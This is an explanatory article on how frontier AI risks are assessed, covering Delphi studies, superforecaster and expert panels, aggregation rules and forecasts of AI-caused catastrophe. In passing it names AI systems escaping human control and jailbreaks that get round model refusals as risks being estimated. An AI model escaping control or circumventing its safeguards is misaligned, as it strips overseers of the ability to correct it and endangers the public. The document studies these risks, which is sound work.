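# Who takes part in frontier AI risk assessment and how assessments are run

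## What a frontier AI risk assessment is and who can be asked

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Older systems did one kind of work, but a general-purpose model does many. The same model writes software, answers questions about chemistry and operates a computer for a user. The frontier has no fixed boundary. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), written by Chinese and foreign experts, defines frontier AI by its capabilities and sets no threshold for model size or the computing power used in training. The experts expect the boundary to move as the technology does.

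Assessing the risk of frontier AI models means identifying the harms they might cause, estimating how likely and severe those harms are, and judging whether they are acceptable. Governments do this to plan and legislate, and companies do it to decide whether and how to release a model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, sorts the harms into malicious use (fraud, cyberattacks, biological weapons), malfunctions (from fabricated facts to systems that escape human control) and systemic effects such as lost jobs. The evidence for these harms is very uneven. People have already been defrauded with AI-generated content, while researchers rely on laboratory studies and theory to assess loss of control.

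### The three steps, followed through one example

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes the risk management steps from international safety standards and examines how well they fit frontier AI. The risk that a chatbot could help someone start an epidemic is enough to show how these steps work.

A risk assessment starts with identification. The assessor names a source of risk (a model that can guide a person through laboratory work), an event (somebody without years of training makes a live influenza virus and releases it), a consequence (an epidemic) and any existing controls, such as the model's refusals or the checks that sellers of synthetic DNA run on their customers. The assessor also needs to specify the size of the consequence, as in "a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths", because "AI could cause a pandemic"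 is too vague for anyone to estimate.

The second step is estimation, which the standards call risk analysis. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked the question of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts across subjects. The median expert, whose answer falls in the middle when all are ranked, gave such an epidemic a 0.3% chance a year, or about one epidemic in 330 years. On the assumption that AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments, the median rose to 1.5%, or about one in 67 years. The second figure is a conditional forecast because it applies only if that assumption holds. The gap between the two figures is the uplift, the change that access to AI makes.

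Conditions can also lower the estimated risk. According to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its own study, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza. The estimate fell to 0.4% if companies also hardened their models against jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's refusals) and the law required DNA sellers to screen customers and orders.

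A risk assessment also has to account for severity. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives an example. If AI enabled an additional 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Expected deaths are probability times death toll, so these figures imply an average toll of roughly 1.4 million per epidemic. The 12,000 is an average over many years. Almost every year would have no deaths from such an attack, but a rare year would have a catastrophic number.

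Evaluation, the last step, compares the estimate with a limit fixed beforehand. Some industries set numerical limits. Ziosi and colleagues cite US aviation, where a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours, and British nuclear power, where a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Frontier AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which require certain safeguards once a model can do a certain thing. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. These companies evaluated the epidemic risk without using a probability.

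Developers also often judge a model by marginal risk, the amount it adds to some baseline. The result depends heavily on which baseline they choose. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is fivefold compared with a world without the model, but the added risk is zero if the baseline already includes a competitor's equally capable model. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can climb unnoticed if baselines keep shifting.

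### Why nobody can simply count

Insurers price house fires by counting past fires. *Dark Speculation* (2025) contrasts frontier AI with medicines, where regulators already know that a drug can damage the liver and need to know how often it does so at a given dose. Some harms from frontier AI have no precedent, and there are others that nobody has imagined yet. Standard probability theory requires a list of distinct events that someone can state, and for frontier AI that list is incomplete.

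AI incident databases depend largely on voluntary reports, so they contain the incidents that attracted attention, which are not necessarily the most frequent or most serious. Even a complete record would describe only past systems. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best models improve markedly from month to month, while major laws take years.

This happened in the epidemic study, where most participants expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute found that OpenAI's model o3 had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. That met the condition for the 1.5% forecast, so experts who stood by their answers should have replaced the 0.3% forecast with 1.5%.

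Developers also hold much of the relevant evidence, and outsiders see only part of it, after a delay. Developers know what data they trained on, which safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests. They have stronger systems in-house than the public can use.

Expert elicitation is the general name for structured procedures that obtain estimates from people with relevant knowledge where data are missing. These people can draw on model tests, usage data and trials of what novices manage with AI help. But no formula turns a test score into a probability of mass death, so the estimate depends on their judgement, and it matters who is asked.

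### Two ways of organising the judgement

In expert-led forecasting, organisers select people and ask them for probabilities on precisely worded questions. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) note in *Forecasting AI Progress* that a forecasting target usually has to be well specified and unambiguously checkable to be valuable, which is why the epidemic question specifies a death toll and a calendar year. This family of methods is meant to produce accurate forecasts, in the form of numbers that can be compared, combined and possibly scored later.

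In a distributed stakeholder process, many bodies or groups each assess the risks in their own field, and a central team combines the results. A health ministry may write up epidemics and an energy ministry power cuts, often as a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Companies, charities and citizens may also contribute. *Steering AI's Future*, an OECD paper (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), distinguishes informative engagement, which only tells people things, from consultative engagement, which asks for their views, and collaborative engagement, in which they work on the product. Only the last two can change an assessment. The paper also recommends foresight, the organised exploration of several possible futures, usually without probabilities.

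This second family is meant to bring other benefits. It covers more risks, because forty departments will think of some that ten forecasters would miss. It also adds legitimacy, because people accept an assessment more readily when they have had a say in it. The third benefit, which officials tend to care about most, is ownership of the response. A ministry that wrote the assessment of a risk has a harder time disowning the plan for it, and the people who must act on the estimate already understand it.

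Some decisions need probabilities more than others. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. They can start planning because the threat is plausible and grave. But deciding how much money to move from flood risk to AI risk, or whether a safeguard is worth its cost, requires someone to estimate how much the risk would change. Even then, two people who accept the same forecast may disagree about what to do because they weigh security against innovation differently.

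Many processes mix the two. Bengio and colleagues had a writing team of researchers, an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, and reviewers from industry and civil society. For future AI capabilities, they used forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios from the OECD.

### Who can be asked

Seven kinds of participant recur, and each has a characteristic blind spot.

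| Participants | What they know | What they tend to lack |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | How models work, what the tests measure, where capabilities are heading | Knowledge of the laboratories, grids or banks under threat |
| Specialists in the threatened field | What an attacker must actually do, and which steps are hard | A current picture of what AI can do |
| Superforecasters | How to turn patchy evidence into probabilities | Depth in the subject; a record on events this rare |
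| Officials | Legal powers, budgets, existing plans, how a response would run | Technical staff, time |
| Developers | Training data, unreleased models, internal tests, patterns of use | Independence from the commercial result |
| Affected people | How a harm arrives in practice and who bears it | An overview of how common it is |
| The public | Which losses they would accept, and for what benefit | Technical detail |

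The epidemic panel was sensibly chosen, but from a narrow group. Its experts came from leading molecular biology laboratories, a research consortium, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks; 78% held a doctorate, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work. They are the right people to ask how hard it is to make a virus, but they have no special standing on how much epidemic risk a country should tolerate.

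Choosing experts is difficult even within one category. *Delphi Process* (Brown, 1968) lists standing among peers, years of experience, access to information and self-rated competence as possible criteria for expertise, and these may not all identify the same people. Some of those invited may also decline or drop out. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues polled specialists on how to forecast AI, 15 of the 32 invited agreed to take part and 12 completed the second round.

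### The Delphi method

When the people chosen for an assessment meet in person, the loudest tends to dominate, and few like to retract what they have said in public. The Delphi method replaces the meeting with questionnaires. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) lists its three features: answers are anonymous, the organisers control the feedback between rounds, and a statistic represents the group's opinion.

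Brown explains the rounds with a forecast of world population in the year 2000:

1. Each expert writes down a number and rates their own competence on the question.
2. The organisers send back the median and the range of the middle half of the answers. Experts may revise, and they give reasons: better birth control for a low figure, say, or medical advances for a high one.
3. Everyone receives a summary of the reasons and criticises those they find unconvincing.
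4. The criticisms go round, the experts give a final number, and the median becomes the group's answer.

*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version of the Delphi method in which people whose estimates fall outside the middle half of the group's answers are invited to defend or reconsider them. A later variant, the IDEA protocol, lets participants discuss before they make a final estimate.

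The RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, developed the Delphi method in its work on nuclear war. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) later described, in the open literature, an experiment of the early 1950s in which seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a given amount. According to Heise's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, four of the experts were economists, and the first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. Brown reports that after five questionnaires the ratio of the highest answer to the lowest had fallen from about 100:1 to about 3:1.

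Agreement does not guarantee accuracy, though, as RAND staff showed in 1964. One group answered almanac questions over four rounds with feedback, and a control group answered twice without it. Feedback narrowed the spread of answers but did not bring the group's answer closer to the truth than the control group's second attempt. Delphi did beat free discussion in a trial where students forecast 16 economic series. Sackman (1974), also at RAND, reviewed the technique in *Delphi Assessment* and called it unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

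In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, participants' forecasts of biological risk converged after they saw the results of a laboratory trial and one another's forecasts. The trial results are a good reason to converge, but other people's forecasts are a doubtful one. Because participants saw both together, the convergence cannot be attributed to either. Researchers still run Delphi studies despite this problem, such as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which had 272 experts.

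### Calibration, and how to combine the answers

The obvious way to choose between judges is to look at their record. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. For example, if someone gives each of 100 events a 10% chance, about ten should happen. If thirty happen, people using the forecasts should read that person's 10% as 30%.

This check barely works for catastrophes. If the true yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic is 0.3%, the chance of ten years without one is 97%. If the risk is 1.5%, the chance is 86%. Ten years without an epidemic are likely in both cases, so they would hardly help anyone tell which forecast was right. Forecasts of when AI will match people at most economically valuable work have a related problem. Sarma and colleagues find that the field lacks resolved forecasts for checking calibration. Organisers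 therefore rely on forecasters' records in other subjects. The superforecasters in the epidemic study had earned theirs in geopolitical tournaments, and it is an assumption that their skill carries over to events this rare.

Assessors must also choose an aggregation rule, which turns many estimates into one and can greatly change the result. Suppose nine experts put the yearly risk of some catastrophe at 0.1% and a tenth puts it at 30%. The median is 0.1%. The mean is (9 × 0.1% + 30%) ÷ 10, or about 3.1%, some thirty times higher. If the catastrophe would kill 1.4 million people, the median implies 1,400 expected deaths a year and the mean about 43,000.

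One advantage of the median is that a single careless or eccentric answer cannot move it. The tenth expert might have misread the question, and under the mean that one answer would make up 97% of the total. The argument for the mean is that we don't know who is right. If each of the ten experts is equally likely to have the true figure, there is a one-in-ten chance that the risk is 30%, which by itself makes the overall risk at least 3%. The median ignores that possibility, and would still be 0.1% if the dissenter had said 90%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten answers and takes the tenth root, is a compromise. It gives about 0.18%, much closer to the majority's figure. Other methods give more weight to people who did well on test questions.

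These rules don't show whether the tenth expert is a crank or the only one who has seen the unreleased model. The organisers can find out by asking for reasons, which is the best argument for a Delphi round. They can also publish all the answers alongside the summary figure. But if the tenth expert was never invited, the median and the mean are both 0.1%, and the panel looks unanimous.

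## Forecasting panels of experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the epidemic study, has also asked panels about the overall danger from AI. The economist Ezra Karger runs the institute with Josh Rosenberg and Philip Tetlock. Tetlock's earlier tournaments identified the first superforecasters. In 2022 the institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which experts and superforecasters answered the same questions and were paid for persuasive arguments. Since June 2025 it has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a larger group that answers a new survey roughly every month.

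### The 2022 tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), most superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical forecasting contest sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, and the others qualified by doing very well on a public forecasting site.

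Experts have no such ranking, so the institute wrote to university departments, companies and think tanks, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. It received about 500 applications. Analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history, then chose 32 specialists in AI, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk and 9 in climate, plus 15 generalists who study long-run threats to humanity. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading danger.

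In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger said the participants were a convenience sample of people willing to spend four months on the project. This could have biased the sample in either direction. The most worried experts may have stayed away because they were busy working on the risks, while three superforecasters declined because they thought the risks were too small to be worth their time.

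Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up of either superforecasters or experts and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to engage with each other. In the fourth, each team read the other teams' forecasts and revised again. This process is closer to the IDEA protocol than to a classic Delphi study, because participants argued with one another directly. They wrote about five million words explaining their reasoning. Teammates voted on whose comments had helped most, and the winners received cash prizes.

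All participants had to answer questions about catastrophe and extinction, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-term questions. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The organisers spent about six months on definitions because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to human extinction.

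### Paying for answers that nobody can check

For a question that resolves soon, organisers can pay forecasters using a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people do best, on average, by stating what they believe. Under one such rule, the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who believes an event has a 20% chance, and says so, expects a penalty of 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. Saying 10% raises the expected penalty to 0.17, and saying 50% raises it to 0.25. The institute set money aside to reward accurate short-run forecasts in 2024 and 2030.

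A bonus payable in 2100 gives forecasters little incentive to be accurate. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) instead proposes reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters predict a particular group's answers without seeing them and earn more the closer they get. In the tournament, participants gave their own estimate of a long-run risk and then predicted the superforecasters' and the experts' answers, but they were rewarded only for the predictions.

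The method depends on whose answers forecasters are asked to predict. A forecaster who expects the group to weigh the evidence well should predict the answer that the evidence supports. Karger says that if forecasters had to predict a random New Yorker's answer to a hard question, the sensible guess might be 50%, whatever they themselves believed.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) compared ways of rewarding forecasters on questions whose answers were soon known. The study randomly split 1,500 members of the public into three groups. The first was paid for accuracy under a proper scoring rule, the second was paid for predicting what superforecasters would say, and the third had neither incentive. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third.

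That is decent evidence for short-run questions, where superforecasters have a track record, but nobody knows how well the target group forecasts outcomes for 2100. The rule also doesn't reward knowledge the group lacks, such as what an expert has learned from seeing an unreleased model.

The people who scored best in the tournament also tended to give lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, compared with 12% for AI experts as a whole. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, thinks this could justify giving the low estimates more weight if reciprocal scores turn out to track accuracy. But that top fifth was only five people, and superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

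### The gap between the two groups

The table gives the median forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts at the end of the tournament.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

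Experts were more pessimistic than superforecasters about some risks, but not all. Both groups put the probability of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, where past impacts supply a rate, at about 0.004%. Their views on how capable AI would become were also fairly close. Experts expected an advanced system, which the organisers defined by a long list of abilities, in 2046, and superforecasters expected it in 2060.

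AI experts and superforecasters disagreed about the effects of AI. The experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2 to 3%. In the written arguments, the less worried participants expected regulation to work and people to keep AI away from critical systems, and they doubted that anything could kill the millions who live in remote places. The more worried participants thought that people would hand those systems over to AI for the sake of efficiency, and that safety research was falling behind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that participants who gave high figures for AI risk also tended to give high figures for biological and nuclear risk, so general outlook probably plays a part too.

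Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the hope that domain experts and skilled forecasters would converge on good predictions. They mostly did not. Over the four months, the experts' median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Even that shift is hard to interpret, because about half the experts had dropped out by the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

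Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm their views once embarrassing feedback became less likely. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but ordinary short-range ones, and they overestimated how much risk others would report. Some participants blamed the format instead. They had spent months typing comments to mostly anonymous usernames and were tired by the time the two groups met.

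*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a Forecasting Research Institute project in which 22 people, some very worried about AI and some not, spent 50 to 100 hours on AI risk. The worried group began with an estimate of about 25% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and ended at 20%, while the other group went from 0.1% to 0.12%. They expected the answer to the most informative question that would resolve by 2030 to close only about one point of the 25-point gap. Over the next 1,000 years, though, the two groups gave 40% and 30% to a broader set of bad outcomes, which means much of their disagreement is about timing.

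Experts and superforecasters also agreed more easily on what to do than on probabilities. When the tournament's organisers asked how they would allocate an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, both groups gave AI the largest share.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In September 2025 the institute published scores for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved. Both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had done so by more. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what then happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

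| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four outcomes are limited evidence for deferring to experts on AI, because they largely reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected. On climate technology the experts did worse. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen.

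Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but no sign that it beat the trend rule.

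The organisers had hoped to learn from the early results whose long-run forecasts to trust, but the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about the long-run risks were all close to zero. The scores therefore cannot help in choosing between forecasts of 2% and 12% for an AI catastrophe by 2100. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030.

### LEAP

Karger's regrets about the tournament included its ad hoc recruitment, its many questions and its dropouts, and LEAP's design differs on each. For LEAP, Murphy and colleagues recruited 339 prominent experts of the kind that policymakers tend to consult. These experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 staff of policy groups and think tanks. More than half of the computer scientists and most of the economists are professors, and 20 of the industry members work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google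 DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Most of the public group had taken an active part in earlier studies, and the institute reweights the group's answers to match the US population.

Panellists answer a survey and explain their answers in writing, but they do not debate. In the first three waves, an expert typically spent 44 minutes on each survey. This keeps busy people taking part, though not all of them answer every time. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The drawback is that nobody has to answer an objection, but this may matter little, since the tournament changed few minds.

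For many quantities, panellists give a best guess and a range by stating the values they think the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. Murphy and colleagues calculated from these answers that about half of the total variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Profession explained very little. Of 408 comparisons between types of expert, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, while chance alone would produce about 5%. Replacing some economists with computer scientists would hardly have changed the early results. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts but expected slightly less progress.

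The first three waves covered general progress, science (including whether AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem) and adoption. Later waves covered robotics, the economy, security, AI research and timelines. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that Wave 8 was the first to repeat an earlier question.

### Wave 9: catastrophe and lesser harms

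Wave 9 ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and covered major risks. The organisers used the tournament's definition of catastrophe (the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years) and asked for forecasts under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers.

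| AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Rapid divided by slow | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which fits the figures for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is about twelvefold. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that risk rises because faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed over whether a disaster could grow so large, and some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports much higher estimates from a Delphi study of 272 experts, who put the probability of catastrophic harm above 5% for all 24 risks they judged, even with pragmatic mitigations.

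Panellists also estimated the chance of a catastrophe from any cause. Under rapid progress, the median expert put it at 15% by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. Under slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30%. Some panellists who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming so involved in every other danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. If that is right, it is unclear which catastrophes count as "caused by AI", and part of the disagreement is about how to classify them.

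Experts and superforecasters thought a much smaller disaster was likely. The organisers asked for the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050, this time without specifying a scenario. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters gave the highest probability, although in 2022 they had thought catastrophe much less likely than experts did.

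Experts and superforecasters estimated that, if such an event happens, there is a 25% chance it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance it comes by 2035. Multiplying these by the experts' probability that the event happens at all gives about a 16% chance by 2031 and 31% by 2035. Respondents most often expected it to involve errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or cyberattacks, followed by military systems. They less often expected transport accidents or deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

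Three other questions dealt with harms and responses short of mass death:

- Losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2031 the median expert expected $46 billion under slow progress and $70 billion under rapid progress, with a one-in-four chance of at least $93 billion in the rapid case.
- China and Russia are the two authoritarian states among the ten largest economies. With no scenario attached, the median expert expected the number to stay about the same through 2040. Under rapid progress, the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would join them.
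- Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

A precisely worded question can be scored fairly and still exclude an event that readers care about, as happened with the last question. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered a halt to foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not count because Anthropic had already released both models.

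### What a conditional forecast can bear

The scenarios may differ in more than the speed of AI progress, so a fivefold difference in risk between two of them does not mean that speeding up AI would multiply the risk by five. A world with rapid progress might also have laxer regulation or a fiercer arms race, and panellists would take that into account. For example, the median expert expected cybercrime losses in 2026 of $25 billion under slow progress and $31 billion under rapid progress. The scenarios describe the state of AI in 2030, which cannot cause fraud in 2026, so the experts were treating the scenario as evidence of what sort of world they were in.

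A comparison from the 2022 tournament has a different flaw, which is that it sets side by side the answers to two different questions. In a follow-up survey, the organisers told participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that could cheaply replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. Hadshar reports that superforecasters then gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100, more than four times the 0.225% they had given earlier for extinction by AI. AI experts went from 2% to 6%. But the follow-up question asked about human extinction without naming a cause, and the tournament's medians for extinction from any cause were already 1% and 6%. Some or all of the apparent rise may therefore come from the change of question.

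A single figure also depends on how likely each scenario is. The institute's account of Wave 9 gives no unconditional forecast for AI-caused catastrophe. In the first LEAP survey, however, experts on average gave a 28% chance of slow progress by 2030, 49% of moderate progress and 23% of rapid progress. If the risk under moderate progress lies between the risks under slow and rapid progress, weighting the scenarios by these probabilities gives an overall risk of 4% to 8% by 2100. That would put LEAP's experts between the tournament's superforecasters and its AI experts.

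The weights are not quite probabilities, however. Whether progress has been "rapid" cannot be measured, so the organisers asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would choose each scenario, in 2030, as the closest match to reality. At LEAP's launch in November 2025, Murphy and colleagues reported the answer as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. Readers on an online forum objected that a scenario can be the closest of three without coming true, and that a share of votes is not the same as a chance of winning. A pollster who expects a candidate to take 55% of the vote, for example, may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

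The two figures would match if the whole panel agreed in 2030, which is unlikely. Suppose that 80% of panellists would recognise a rapid world, and that 10% would call a slower world rapid. A panellist who gives the rapid world a probability *p* should then predict a vote share of 0.8*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*). Setting that equal to 23% gives *p* of about 19%. If panellists disagreed more, the correction could be larger, in either direction. The forecasts were sound but had been misdescribed, and the institute accepted the criticism and rewrote the finding. It now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

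### Anchors and tiny probabilities

The most awkward evidence against these numbers comes from the institute's own experiment. The institute asked several hundred members of the public for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 2%, between those of the superforecasters and the experts. It then showed the same people eight or ten examples of unlikely events with their probabilities and asked again. The median fell by a factor of 600,000, to one in 30 million.

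This could mean that the first answer was an artefact. People mostly see percentages between 5 and 95, so someone who thinks an event extremely unlikely may write 1% or 2% because no smaller number comes to mind. The second answer is also doubtful, because when the researchers removed the least likely examples, several people moved to the lowest one remaining. They may have meant only that the risk was tiny, without having a particular size in mind.

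Experts and superforecasters may do the same, but as of 2024 the institute had not run the experiment on them. One of its staff, speaking personally, replied to critics that the effect was probably weaker among tournament participants, because most experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. That is plausible, but the experiment found a factor of 600,000, so a much weaker effect could still change the result tenfold or a hundredfold.

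Examples can also help people estimate small probabilities. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000, she raised her estimate to one in 70,000. The correct figure was around one in 50,000. Karger plans to test which ways of asking work best on questions like this, with known answers, and then use them for risks that have no record. He concedes that the last step is a leap because extinction by AI, unlike death by lightning, has no base rate.

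Scoring offers little help with very low probabilities. Under the squared penalty described earlier, if the event doesn't happen, a forecaster who said 1% loses 0.0001 and one who said one in a million loses practically nothing. The two forecasts differ by a factor of 10,000 and would justify entirely different budgets, but the difference in penalty is too small for any prize to motivate forecasters to think carefully about which is right.

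Karger points out that the truth may lie outside the range of both groups' forecasts, and he does not ask anyone to believe either group. He suggests running a calculation twice, once with the superforecasters' estimate of about 0.3% for extinction by AI and once with the experts' 3%. If both lead to the same decision, the groups' disagreement does not matter for that decision. When the economist Matt Clancy used the tournament's forecasts to estimate whether faster science does more good than harm, his results depended heavily on which group's forecasts he used.

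## A Delphi study of 272 AI experts

MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran the Delphi study with the University of Queensland. The study's estimates were much higher than LEAP's. The researchers surveyed 272 specialists in late 2025 to rank 24 risks and learn who experts think should deal with each, and published *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* in June 2026. The best-known result is that experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years.

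### Who took part

Participants needed either two years in a relevant role, such as a post at an AI lab, a government AI agency or a think tank, or three substantive research contributions on AI risk or governance. Well-circulated preprints counted. Of the 272 participants, 269 met the first condition and 231 met the second, so only three qualified through research alone. These criteria select for work on AI risk and don't measure forecasting skill.

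The researchers recruited participants in four ways. They emailed people from a database of conference attendees, authors and referrals, asked participants to nominate colleagues, posted a public self-nomination form, and approached others through professional networks. They could track responses only for the first two channels, where 163 of the 826 people invited (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 participants (40% of the panel) came through the form and the networks, and the researchers don't know how many people saw those invitations without responding. They acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues.

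| Region | Number | Employer | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 91 | University | 102 |
| Europe | 76 | Other research organisation | 54 |
| Asia | 17 | Other company | 30 |
| Oceania | 15 | Other organisation | 20 |
| Middle East | 6 | Government | 12 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 3 | Frontier AI company | 9 |
| Africa | 2 | | |
| Other | 1 | | |
| Not recorded | 61 | Not recorded | 45 |

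Participants came from 37 countries, but 79% of those with a recorded region were in North America or Europe. Men made up 68% of those who gave their gender and women 26%. Only nine people worked at frontier AI companies, so very few could have known much about unreleased models.

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study. According to MIT, the bank reviewed the design but did not influence how the data were collected, analysed or reported. Two of the paper's 188 authors work for the bank. Many of the authors also sat on the panel, so they were partly reporting their own opinions.

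### Three rounds

In September 2025, participants gave their first ratings and could add reasons. In October, they saw histograms of the group's answers and anonymous comments, at least some of which an AI system had summarised, and could revise their own answers. They repeated this in November. The survey form carried earlier answers forward, which saved time but also made it easiest to leave them unchanged. Of the 272 participants, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. Retention was better than in the 2022 tournament, which lost about half its experts.

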